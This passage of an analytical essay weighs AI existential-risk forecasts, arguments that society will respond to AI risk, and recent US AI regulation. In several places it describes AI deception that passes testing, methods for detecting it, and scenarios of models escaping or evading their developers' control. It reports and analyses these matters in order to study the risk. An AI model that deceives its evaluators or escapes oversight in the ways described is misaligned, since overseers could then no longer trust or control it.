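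These rules describe an ideal reasoner with a complete set of probabilities, and Carlsmith warns against applying them too strictly to people. On some days he can't see how AI could go well, and on others the argument for catastrophe seems oddly specific to him. Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their estimates depend on which part that is. If someone's estimate swings by several points in a week, the 0.6-point change from a committee vote is sensible to calculate but too small to notice in their estimates.

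### The Metaculus questions from 2023 to 2026

Metaculus runs several questions on AI and human extinction, each with its own definition. In its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), forecasters estimate how likely AI is to be the cause if a global catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and how likely an AI catastrophe is to kill at least 95%. Since 2024, Metaculus has also asked whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, and whether AI will reduce the population below 5,000 before 2100.

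| Question | October 2024 to early 2025 | Autumn 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a global catastrophe occurs, is AI the cause? | 30–40% | 25–27% | 25% |
| If AI causes a catastrophe, do at least 95% die? | 50–57% | 30% | no reading |
| Are humans extinct five years after AGI? | 1–7% | 2% | 1% |
| Does AI cut the population below 5,000 before 2100? | 1–2% | 2% | no reading |

These figures are the site's ordinary community forecasts, so they do not continue the September 2023 series, which came from a formula that gives more weight to forecasters with good records. The essay *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* calculated the chance of losing at least 95% of the population by 2100 implied by the Ragnarök questions, and got 3.66% with the weighted forecasts and 12.16% with the community ones. Joining the two series would therefore show a large jump caused by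 the change of formula. Readings a year apart also can't show how forecasts changed in the weeks around the executive order, so Horn's observation remains unchecked.

The clearest change in the forecasts is a fall during 2025. Around January, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that AI would be the cause, if a global catastrophe occurred, at 36.9%, and *Probability of AI-caused disaster* gave 40% at about the same time. The Metaculus figure was down to 28% by August, then hardly moved, and was 25% in June 2026. Metaculus forecasters' estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity fell further, from 57% in December 2024 to 30% in autumn 2025. Their estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause stayed at about 33%. Multiplying the three estimates gives a rough chance that AI kills at least 95% of humanity, which fell from 6.6% in early 2025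 to 2.7% that autumn.

This fall did not follow the adoption of new US rules. The estimates came down in the year when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, one of the measures that Horn had expected to lower them. The timing doesn't show how forecasters reacted to the revocation, which came in January 2025, because AI systems also improved during those months, other governments made their own decisions, and the set of forecasters changed. The number of people answering the 95% question grew from 230 to 309. If most of the newcomers gave low figures, they could have lowered the median a lot without any of the earlier forecasters changing their minds.

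Whatever lowered the Ragnarök figures did not make the forecasters on a related Metaculus question more confident that people would survive an early AGI. In *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022), their estimate of the risk if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029 was 50% in both early 2025 and November 2025. Their estimate for arrival after 2060 rose from 8% to 15% over the same period.

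The median Metaculus forecast for extinction within five years of AGI rose from 1% in October 2024 to 7% in early 2025, then fell to 2% in October 2025, when 142 people had answered the version of the question opened in 2024. By 26 July 2026 it was back at 1%, with 168 forecasters. The July median is too early to reflect any policy event of autumn 2026.

A median this low would hardly show a reasonable response to policy news. In the worked example, the forecaster who had given regulation a 70% chance cuts her risk estimate by about 18% of its value when regulation arrives. The same proportional cut would take 2% to 1.6%, which still rounds to 2%. The median also doesn't show how the most worried forecasters respond. On Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, the median in October 2024 was 1% but the mean was 13.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. If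 they had all halved their estimates, like the participant who went from 60% to 30%, the median would still have been 1%.

Some answers are also hard to reconcile. In October 2025, the roughly 1,800 people who had answered jzima's (2017) *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* gave extinction from any cause a 1% chance. The 76 people who had answered lbiii's (2024) question gave a 2% chance that AI alone would cut the population below 5,000. One person could believe both by expecting a few thousand survivors to recover, but it seems more likely that the two questions attracted different people.

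Forecasters also don't have much to gain from getting these questions right. A Metaculus user joked that the best strategy is to enter the lowest possible chance of extinction, since nobody will be around to deduct points if it happens. In the comments under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, one reader replied that this hardly matters for a question about 2100. The reader put the chance that the user would be alive, Metaculus would exist, and the user would still care about the points at something like 1 in 10,000, but conceded that the incentive may matter somewhat for questions with nearer dates.

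In the comments under that post, a forecaster called Linch also warns against deferring to these questions. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* recounts that Linch thought one of their own comments had arguably changed the community's estimates by about 10%. By comparison, news that raises the chance of regulation from 70% to 80% in the worked example changes the forecast by about 6% of its value.

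## The argument that society will respond to AI risk

A forecast that ignores how governments and the public will respond to AI risk should be corrected, but the size of the correction depends on how well people usually respond to dangers they foresee. Stefan Schubert argued in 2016 that forecasters tend to underestimate this response. In November 2023, shortly after the Bletchley summit, Matthew Barnett applied the idea to AI, arguing that society would deal with several parts of the problem without further help from the small community that had worried about it for years. If they are right, estimates that assume society won't respond are too high.

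### Schubert's case for sleepwalk bias

Schubert's examples are predictions of disasters that did not allow for the work people then did to prevent them. Karl Marx predicted that the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution. Others predicted environmental disasters and shortages of natural resources, or expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000 because many programs stored the year as two digits. Schubert wrote that most or all of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not acted with determination and ingenuity.

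He thinks this happens partly because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. Anyone can extend a graph of rising computer power, but predicting what a legislature will do when that power reaches a frightening level takes a model of politics, which few people who draw such graphs have.

The other cause is that people confuse predictions with warnings. Someone who says the world will run out of oil may mean only that it will unless people find more or use less. Schubert thinks speakers often shift between the two meanings, which makes their statements too pessimistic as forecasts.

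A reader compared Schubert's idea to a "law" proposed by the cartoonist Scott Adams, that people find a way to avoid any slow-moving disaster they can see coming. Schubert replied that his own claim was weaker. He said sleepwalk bias is one reason to think we are too pessimistic, but other considerations might outweigh it and leave us too optimistic overall. He also acknowledged that people who study existential risk have thought about it for a long time and might have overcome the bias, or even overcorrected for it.

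Soon after publishing the post, he added that people are more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster when they can't see the danger in time or can't do anything about it. He guessed that forecasters don't distinguish enough between risks, so they sometimes expect too little sleepwalking but more often too much. He advised modeling the likely response to each risk separately. With AI, people disagree about both conditions. Some expect dangerous abilities to appear with little notice, and some doubt that anyone would know what to do even with years of notice.

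### Predictions that defeat themselves

Publishing a forecast can also change the risk. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives the example of climate scientists who predict a high chance of extreme warming. Alarmed governments adopt strong climate policies, and extreme warming becomes less likely. A reassuring forecast can have the opposite effect. Most forecasts do neither, because nobody who could change the outcome reacts to them. For example, astronomers can predict when the Sun will swallow the Earth without affecting when it happens.

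Suppose the risk of some disaster is 30% if the leading expert publishes a forecast of zero, and each percentage point she adds to her forecast frightens people into reducing the risk by half a point. If she publishes 30%, the true risk falls to 15%, half of what she forecast. If she then publishes 15%, people relax and the risk rises to 22.5%. Only a forecast of 20% is accurate, because it lowers the risk by ten points, to 20%.

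A commenter on the essay argued that there is usually some forecast that stays accurate after people respond to it. On a graph of the true risk against the published forecast, a curve with no jumps must somewhere meet the line where the two are equal. The commenter added that the same holds for a forecaster who publishes many numbers at once. The argument can fail when people's response is all or nothing. If a government acts only on forecasts above 10%, and its action cuts the risk from 20% to 5%, then the true risk is 5% after any forecast above 10% and 20% after any other, so no forecast is accurate.

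Even when an accurate number exists, an expert may be tempted to publish a different one. In the first example, she could lower the true risk from 20% to 15% by claiming that it was 30%. Schubert suggested that this might be why people predict disasters instead of warning about them. A warning of what will happen if nobody acts is easy to dismiss, because everyone knows that somebody will act. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* offers a similar explanation for why climate scientists often sound more alarmed in the popular media than in their papers. They worry that allowing for society's response would calm the fears that drive it.

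Conditional forecasts avoid the problem. In the all-or-nothing example, the expert can publish forecasts of 20% if the government does nothing and 5% if it acts. The government's reaction determines which forecast applies, but doesn't make either one wrong. Readers can also see how much difference action would make. The essay suggests that published AI estimates differ partly because forecasters assume different responses without saying so, and conditional forecasts would make those assumptions explicit. However, anyone who wants an unconditional forecast still has to estimate how likely each response is.

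### Objections to the examples

Schubert's readers objected that he had picked cases in which things turned out well. People also foresaw the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries, and both happened anyway. One reader cited climate change as a disaster that arrived despite warnings, and another pointed to coral reefs and to the aquifers under the American Great Plains, which farmers are draining. It is also hard to find a pattern in past warnings of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record one that came true.

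Some of the successes are doubtful too. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, there are at least three possible explanations: people prevented it, they were lucky, or the danger was never real. Only the first supports Schubert's argument. In response to Adams's example of nuclear war, one reader pointed out that the Cold War included several very close calls and ended when the Soviet Union collapsed, which surprised almost everyone. That makes it a poor example of people foreseeing a disaster and avoiding it. Another reader suspected that many famous predictions of doom were false alarms that the media had enjoyed repeating.

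Thomas Malthus is the standard example of a failed prophet, perhaps wrongly. A reader noted that he predicted famine only if the population grew without limit, and that he discussed ways people might limit it, such as marrying later. If that is right, Malthus made a conditional forecast that later generations remembered as unconditional. This would support Schubert's point that people easily confuse the two, but it would also remove one case of a forecaster underestimating society's response.

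A proper test of whether forecasters usually underestimate society's response would start with a representative sample of disaster predictions, collected without regard to how they turned out. It would then compare the response each forecaster assumed with what people actually did. One reader proposed gathering such a sample but conceded that it would be hard. Without one, the examples show only that forecasters can underestimate the response. Some may make the opposite mistake and expect action that never comes, which readers called "anti-sleepwalk bias".

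An optimistic forecast can also be self-defeating, as Schubert acknowledged. In the example of the expert, publishing a forecast of 10% would leave the true risk at 25%. He therefore thought it would be dangerous if reading about sleepwalk bias led people to reduce their efforts. A forecaster with no audience can ignore this problem and correct for the bias.

### Barnett's premises

Barnett began by arguing that many stories about AI catastrophe assume what he called an inattentive humanity. His clearest example was a 2022 scenario by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn. In it, a criminal uses AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, a model trying to escape its data centre attempts to start a cult, and a medical AI hacks a large computer cluster. The public forgets each incident as quickly as it would an oil spill. Schubert called this implausible at the time. People understand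 oil spills and don't expect one to lead to worse ones, whereas these harms would come from a poorly understood technology that was getting more powerful every year.

Barnett traced the assumption back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a small team in a basement whose AI improves itself until it far surpasses people. If an unknown AI can take over the world within weeks, governments have no reason to regulate it beforehand. In 2017, Yudkowsky also argued that no event would ever serve as a "fire alarm" that made it socially acceptable to act.

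Barnett seems right about these stories, but his observation lowers a risk estimate only if the forecaster also assumed that society would not respond seriously. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 already allowed for a serious response.

Barnett then argued that the events of 2023 had refuted the assumption. The extinction statement, the congressional hearings, the executive order and the summit all came while AI was, in his words, "still relatively harmless" and had hardly affected the economy. If governments did this much about chatbots, he expected them to do far more about visibly dangerous systems. When readers objected that the new measures were weak, he replied that his point was about the trend, and that he did not think current policies were enough.

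Several readers thought he had given society too much credit. One wrote that these measures had not "just happened", because people worried about AI risk had put a huge effort into them. Another tested this by looking at China, where such worries had less influence. China regulated deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in 2022, and in 2023 it required developers of generative AI to test their models for bad behaviour. The European Union had also drafted its AI Act before many people were talking about extinction. But the same reader thought concern about existential risk had clearly shaped key parts of the US order, and noted that the Chinese tests did not focus on catastrophes. So governments may well regulate AI without pressure from worried researchers, but aim at other harms.

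The question of credit matters a good deal to someone deciding where to work, but less to an unconditional forecast, which includes whatever advocates will do. Barnett made a similar point when a reader asked for predictions about a world without the advocates. He thought such predictions had little value because the advocates would almost certainly intervene.

The events of 2023 are evidence that there will be more regulation. Barnett needed two further premises to conclude from this that existential risk is lower.

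One of Barnett's premises was that AI capabilities will grow continuously and noticeably over years. That would give governments time to act. If weaker systems show the same faults as the dangerous ones that follow, it would also let researchers study those faults and developers fix them, even without new laws. Readers challenged this premise more than Barnett's claims about politics. One wrote that progress may be gradual now because people still do most of the important work in AI research, but that it could become too fast for regulators to follow once AI systems can improve themselves without people. Another thought the final rise would most likely take months. A third defended Yudkowsky's basement scenario as a claim mainly about how few new ideas a very capable AI would need, rather than how many people would build it. Years of visible progress followed by a few months of drastic change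 would fit both the events of 2023 and much of the story Barnett rejected.

The other premise was that governments often listen to well-informed experts and will adjust their rules as evidence accumulates. Barnett expected roughly the regulations that safety researchers from LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, would write if they were in charge. This would lower the risk if those researchers know what to ask for. But if nobody has worked out how to control a very capable system, a government that follows the best available advice will still lack a solution.

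Barnett concluded from this that society would probably handle some parts of the problem by default. His main example was deception, in which an AI behaves well under testing while it pursues other aims. He made an exception for what he called value drift, a gradual long-term change in the goals of future AI systems, which he thought people were not close to addressing. He worried more about hasty, badly aimed AI rules than about having none. As an example of bad regulation, he cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law that made it illegal to break digital locks even when the copying itself was lawful. Some people think the law discouraged cryptography research around the world.

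He put no figure on the risk of catastrophe in the essay. He accepted that aggressive action might do little to reduce the chance of extinction, either because people design the measures badly or because the technical problem is too hard for any normal amount of regulation to solve. He saw no strong evidence that the problem is that hard, but he took the danger of badly designed rules seriously.

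### The forecast of rules against deception

Barnett did give a probability for regulation. He put it at 60–90% that the United States would adopt AI safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. His examples of such requirements included

- testing a model in a realistic simulation,
- altering its internal settings to make it "drunk" and then interrogating it,
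- having a second model act as a lie detector,
- examining its inner workings for hidden motives, and
- making many slightly different copies in the hope that an honest one would expose the others.

He raised the range to 75–94% for the case in which transformative AI arrives before 2035, presumably because he expected more capable systems to frighten governments into acting. But this range counts any rules that arrive before 2035, even if they come after the technology. If the technology arrived in 2030 and the rules followed in 2034, they might be too late.

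Barnett also turned the prediction into a question on Manifold, where people bet with play money. Traders gave it 82% in early February 2026, inside his original range, according to the list of related markets on Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* A Metaculus question with the same deadline, *Will global-catastrophic-risk-focused evaluation of certain AI systems by accredited bodies become mandatory*, is about a stricter requirement. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order in 2026?* covers the near future, and counts only new requirements that the government imposes because of a model's general capability.

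| What the US government would adopt | Deadline | Chance | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that include ways of uncovering AI deception | before 2035 | 82% | Manifold, February 2026 |
| Mandatory evaluations for global catastrophic risk by accredited bodies | before 2035 | 45% | Metaculus, June 2026 |
| Testing and evaluation requirements for the most advanced models | by 2028 | 82% | Manifold, February 2026 |
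| Mandatory AI safety checks | before 20 January 2029 | 35% | Metaculus, June 2026 |
| A licence requirement for developing the most advanced models | by 2028 | 49% | Manifold, February 2026 |
| A new AI safety statute or executive order | in 2026 | 26% | Manifold, May 2026 |

Manifold's traders gave testing requirements by 2028 an 82% chance, while Metaculus forecasters gave safety checks with a similar deadline a 35% chance. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, but prices can also be far off because many of these questions have few traders. The 45% chance given to evaluations by accredited bodies suggests that forecasters become much less confident when a question requires independent examiners and specifies catastrophic risk.

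The 82% figure is also the wrong probability to use in a risk forecast, because the market depends on whether the rules include methods for uncovering deception, not on whether those methods work. Barnett said he was not claiming they would be foolproof. One of his readers bet on yes but still thought that, if nobody had built a superintelligence by 2035, detecting and fixing deception would probably remain mostly unsolved. Barnett and this reader would win their bets on the same outcome, though only Barnett saw the rules as a sign that society was coping.

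### Replies to Barnett

Many people who replied accepted that regulation was coming but doubted that it would deal with the difficult parts of the problem. When Barnett asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, which policies he still expected governments not to adopt, Habryka named any system of tests that a deceptive AI could not fool. Another reader explained that such tests are hard to legislate because people use "deception" for several different things, each of which may need its own tests. Nobody yet has the tools to catch the most worrying kinds, so requiring tests for them by law would not make the tests work. The reader had been pleasantly surprised by the executive order but thought that a sound general statement about AI risk was a long way from the specific measures needed.

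A third reader suggested that the argument about governments was really about how hard alignment is, that is, how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. This reader thought that people did not understand AI systems well enough to build very powerful ones safely, so little short of a complete halt would help much. Barnett could therefore find the same announcements encouraging while this reader was almost unmoved by them, even if both understood the politics correctly.

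Suppose news raises the chance of ordinary safety rules from 50% to 80%. The following figures are invented to show how the effect on a forecast depends on the difficulty of alignment.

| Alignment is | Risk without rules | Risk with rules | Forecast before the news | Forecast after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 2% | 1% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| moderately hard | 25% | 10% | 17.5% | 13% |
| extremely hard | 85% | 80% | 82.5% | 81% |

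The news lowers the middle forecast by 4.5 points and the others by at most 1.5. If alignment is easy, there is little risk for regulation to remove, and if alignment is extremely hard, ordinary regulation leaves most of the risk in place. Barnett's argument therefore gives people the most reason to lower their forecasts if they think careful developers would probably succeed and careless ones would probably fail.

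In another reply, a reader questioned whether political talk would lead to action, and asked for case studies or a base rate for how often a burst of speeches and hearings soon produces real measures. The reader feared that governments would delay action on AI, water it down, or direct it at lesser risks before moving on to the next crisis, but still thought that people who had expected nothing useful from government should revise their views. Others pointed out that tobacco and asbestos companies had escaped serious restrictions for decades. Regulation that slow would come too late if the dangerous period for AI comes within ten years. The US record so far also gives some support to these doubts. Manifold's question about whether the US would move to ban companies from publishing models with dangerous capabilities by the end of 2025 resolved as no, more than two years after the Bletchley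 summit.

Governments might also make things worse. In a separate discussion on LessWrong, one participant agreed that they had been generally pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021, but thought it was too early to know how much pessimism was right. They still considered it pretty likely that some interventions would be "actively catastrophically counter-productive". In the earlier worked example, the risk was 14% without effective regulation and 8% with it. If there is also a 30% chance that new rules backfire and raise the risk to 18%, the average risk with new rules is 70% of 8% plus 30% of 18%, or 11%. A forecaster who assumed that new rules always help would then lower her estimate by six percentage points when she should lower it by three.

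Another participant in that discussion drew the more optimistic lesson that pessimists who had been wrong about governments should also become less sure of their other views, including their belief in sudden progress and their high estimates of doom. This would be a reason to lower a risk forecast even if the new rules achieve nothing. The point is fair for someone whose beliefs both came from a habit of trusting a detailed private model over ordinary experience. It applies less to someone who misjudged politicians but reached a view of the technology from separate evidence.

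### What tournament participants said in 2022

More than a year before Barnett's essay, forecasters had debated many of the same arguments in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The team summaries that Hadshar quotes mostly refer to optimists and pessimists, without identifying which were superforecasters and which were experts. The superforecasters' low medians suggest that many of them found the optimists more convincing.

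One team came close to Schubert's idea when it noted that AI safety had become a popular subject and would probably keep developing, and that people tend to "under-forecast 'defense'" when a situation is very uncertain and there is no base rate. Optimists in another team generally thought that regulation and control would develop if and when AI became a risk. A participant in a third team suggested that the countries where most leading AI researchers want to live could pass laws that steer the researchers toward safer work, for example by forbidding anyone to train an AI to "optimize humans".

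Optimists also expected protection that did not depend on new laws, so their estimates would have been low even if they expected parliaments to do nothing. Several thought that people would see the danger of giving an AI control over nuclear weapons and would keep a human in charge. One team pointed out that if an AI turned against humanity and began to take over mines, chip factories and robot production, any of several countries with serious military forces might try to stop it, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan.

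The pessimists in one team did not seem to think regulation was possible. Other participants gave more detailed reasons to expect a weak response. People might dismiss the threat because it sounds strange, or accept it but give it little attention because cancer and car accidents feel more pressing. Companies would chase profits. Armed forces would want faster decisions and might let machines make more of them. If a system became much more capable than anyone expected, society might have no time to prepare.

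One team cited a separate forecasting contest as slight evidence of how well forecasters judge defensive efforts. Participants had underestimated AI progress on most of the tests they were asked about, but overestimated it on the one test somewhat related to safety. If that pattern were general, which a single test can't establish, it would be a case of anti-sleepwalk bias.

Optimists who had written in 2022 that regulation would appear once AI became a risk had already counted on something like the 2023 executive order, so it mostly confirmed their view. The order gave forecasters who had thought regulation impossible much more reason to revise their estimates. Barnett's essay was therefore a stronger argument against the pessimists' estimates than for lowering the superforecasters' 0.38%.

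### Barnett's later views

In April 2024, Barnett restated his position in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a forum thread he opened in 2020. He still expected society to respond strongly to AI without any intervention from the effective altruism movement, but his main worry was now overregulation. He wrote that societies usually regulate new technologies too much, and that he found it hard to name one that was clearly underregulated. He concluded that campaigning for more AI regulation would probably push society further past the best level of regulation.

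Ryan Greenblatt replied with some candidates, including synthetic biology and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses or other germs more dangerous to study them. He thought AI was massively underregulated, even leaving alignment aside. He estimated a roughly 3% chance that someone would build an AI that year that could speed up AI research tenfold, and he considered the danger of a foreign power stealing it reason enough to require very high security. Barnett asked why he thought the biological examples needed more regulation.

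Overregulation in Barnett's sense also does not imply safety, because a government can heavily burden ordinary uses of a technology and leave its most dangerous use almost untouched. A high base rate of overregulation would support a forecast of many rules, and perhaps of slower progress, but it would provide little evidence about whether those rules address the risk of catastrophe.

The rest of the summary suggests that Barnett's optimism did not depend mainly on regulation. He thought alignment would probably be fairly easy. He had spent dozens of hours testing GPT-4 and found it more law-abiding and ethical than a large share of people, even in unusual thought experiments that were probably not in its training data. Since judging an action is usually easier than producing one, he expected people to be able to supervise an AI slightly smarter than themselves, use it to help supervise a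 smarter one, and so on. Greenblatt objected that this reasoning seemed to imply that GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, could supervise GPT-4 through a chain of models in between. Researchers who had tested such a chain found that it helped with chess puzzles but not with training ChatGPT to give answers that people prefer.

Barnett also doubted that any single AI would become strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expected AI systems with their own goals to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people. He was fairly content to give such systems some control over the future, because he thought they would probably be conscious and would share many human ideas. He would therefore accept some futures that other forecasters count as a permanent loss of human control.

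Someone with these views is close to the top row of the table, where new rules hardly change the forecast. Barnett could expect more regulation than almost anyone and still have little reason to lower his risk estimate when it arrived. Readers who think alignment is harder than he does can accept his evidence about governments, but they would also have to accept his view of the technology to share his confidence about the outcome.

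## From announced rules to lower risk

Someone who expects regulation to help still has to decide how much a particular announcement should lower their forecast of existential risk. Legislators may reject the proposed rule, a later government may repeal it, regulators may lack the staff to enforce it, or the rule may address a different danger. AI rules have run into most of these problems since 2023.

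### From announcement to effect

An announced rule lowers existential risk only if five conditions hold. Someone with the authority must adopt it, and it must stay in force until the dangerous systems arrive. Regulators must enforce it, or companies must obey it for other reasons. It must cover the systems and conduct that could lead to a catastrophe. Finally, obeying it must make the catastrophe less likely.

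Suppose the forecaster who puts the risk at 14% without effective regulation and 8% with it learns that a government has announced a rule she had not expected at all. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the government will adopt the rule and keep it. If it does, she gives enforcement a 70% chance, and if regulators enforce the rule, she thinks there is a 50% chance that it addresses the right danger. Multiplying 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 gives a 21% chance of the full 6-point reduction, so the announcement lowers her forecast by about 1.3 points, from 14% to 12.7%.

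The fifth step needs no number here because her 8% already assumes regulation that works. If she doubted that a well-aimed and enforced rule would work, she would also have to multiply by the chance that it does. A 50% chance would halve the benefit to about 0.6 percentage points.

| What she knows | Chance of the full benefit | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has proposed a rule | 0% | 14% |
| The government has announced one | 21% | 12.7% |
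| It has adopted the rule and will keep it | 35% | 11.9% |
| Regulators are also enforcing it | 50% | 11% |
| The rule also addresses the right danger | 100% | 8% |

If any step fails, her forecast goes back to 14%. Adoption usually gets the most press coverage, but it lowers her forecast by only 0.8 points. Half of the total fall comes from learning that the rule addresses the right danger, which she can often find out early by reading the text. The announcement doesn't lower her forecast at all if the rule is about copyright, but lowers it by 2.5 points if the text shows on the first day that the rule addresses the right danger.

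If she had already given this rule a 10% chance of having its full effect, the announcement would lower her forecast by only about 0.7 points.

### Where multiplication goes wrong

In an online discussion of warning shots, one forecaster used the same method and got a very small number. The question supposed that humanity was heading for doom without any warning shots, and asked for the chance that one or more would tip the outcome towards a flourishing future. The forecaster gave these estimates:

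- 75% that a warning shot happens
- 50% that people in AI alignment and effective altruism have a good plan for reacting to it
- 35% that they have enough influence to get the plan carried out
- 5% that the plan tips the outcome

The product is 0.66%. The forecaster called the numbers very rough and thought the result was pretty high for something that could make a difference to AI risk.

Modest errors in the same direction compound quickly in a chain like this. Raising each of the last three estimates by half gives 2.2%, more than three times the forecaster's original answer. The chain also counts only successes in which this particular community has the plan, but governments might react well to a warning shot without that plan. A 2% chance of that after a warning shot would add about 1.5 percentage points, more than twice the original answer.

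The steps probably also depend on each other. People with a good plan should find it easier to gain influence, so the third estimate should be higher if the second step has succeeded. The same problem arises with regulation. Suppose governments are equally likely to be serious about AI risk or distracted from it, and each step's chance of success depends on which is true.

| Governments are | Adopted and kept | Enforced | Right danger | All three |
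|---|---|---|---|---|
| serious | 90% | 90% | 80% | 65% |
| distracted | 30% | 50% | 20% | 3% |
| average of the two | 60% | 70% | 50% | 34% |

The first three averages are the forecaster's original numbers, but the chance that all three steps succeed is 34%, not 21%, so the announcement should lower the risk forecast by 2 points instead of 1.3. Multiplying the numbers gives the right answer only if each is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. A government that has adopted and kept a rule is more likely to be a serious one, so the chance of enforcement should be 80%. Once regulators are enforcing the rule, the chance that it has the right aim should be about 71%.

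The steps can also work against each other, since the rules that would restrict companies most are often the hardest to pass. Suppose half of all proposals are strict, with a 30% chance of adoption and a 90% chance of addressing the right danger, while the other half are mild, with a 90% chance of adoption and a 10% chance of addressing the right danger. The averages are still 60% and 50%, but only 18% of proposals succeed at both steps, instead of the 30% expected if the steps were independent. With a 70% chance of enforcement, the announcement should lower the forecast by about 0.8 points.

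The chain also treats every step as all or nothing. A company may follow a well-aimed but unenforced rule because its lawyers or customers insist. If such a rule delivers 2 of the 6 points, that possibility adds about 0.2 points to the value of the original announcement. Rules aimed at another danger can also do some good, for instance by providing a regulator with staff who understand the technology.

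For these reasons, 1.3 points is a rough figure that could easily be half or twice as large. For a forecaster with these doubts, it is still much closer to the truth than 6 points.

### The US executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 took effect without a vote in Congress. Its reporting requirements covered training plans and safety tests but gave officials no new power to block a release. The next president could also revoke the order without a vote, and Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025. By then, the Commerce Department had not finished a rule, proposed in September 2024, that would have made the reporting routine.

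A forecaster in 2023 could have allowed for the order's repeal, since a presidential election was only a year away. Someone who gave the order a 50% chance of surviving should have halved its expected effect on risk. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it, so most of the bad news was known by election night, and a careful forecaster should hardly have changed their forecast when the order was revoked.

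The government kept some of what the order had started, including the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed. In June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary scheme for examining the most capable ("frontier") models before their public release. A forecaster who had raised her risk estimate in January 2025 by the full amount she had earlier subtracted for the order would then have had reason to lower it slightly.

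### State laws

A veto in California delayed and weakened regulation of frontier AI but didn't end it. In August 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to write safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down. It took effect in January 2026.

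New York's RAISE Act also changed after the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the agreed changes included lowering penalties, creating an oversight office, and limiting the law to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, about a year and a half after the legislature passed the original bill. For a forecaster who expects the greatest danger within five years, a delay like that uses up a good part of the time available, though it matters little if advanced AI is decades away.

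The law addresses dangers similar to those in existential-risk forecasts. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, these incidents include ones in which a model gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack without human oversight, or evades its developer's control. The thresholds are far below extinction, but a developer that prevents smaller incidents may also prevent some larger ones.

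New York has begun preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. The state opened a registration portal for developers on 10 November 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit a week later. The fines are small for the companies the law covers. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with revenue just above the law's threshold takes in $3 million in a little over two days, and one with revenue of $50 billion does so in about half an hour. Companies may still obey to avoid bad publicity or lawsuits, but the fines alone would not deter a company that expected to make billions from a risky release.

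Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. That is a reasonable case for the laws, but a developer can publish an honest account of a dangerous plan and then follow it. Transparency lowers the risk only if regulators, investors, staff or the public act on what they learn, which adds another uncertain step. The 6 points in the example were for effective regulation as a whole, and a single reporting law might be worth a small fraction of that even if companies obeyed it fully.

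These laws also have to survive in court and in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. But that December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate opposing HB 286, a bill on safety plans and incident reports for frontier developers. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

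Colorado adopted its AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department were suing over it and before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's complaint that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The original law mainly concerned discrimination by automated decisions, so its loss hardly affects existential risk. But the replacement suggests that a forecaster should not treat a signed state law as permanent.

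The Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress in November 2026 improved the outlook for strong state laws. Before the election, the main House bill on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Democratic rewrite that would override only weaker state laws and require audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. The audits would address one of the dangers safety researchers worry about most, but the bill's Republican co-author has not accepted the changes, and the president could veto the bill.

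### The EU AI Act

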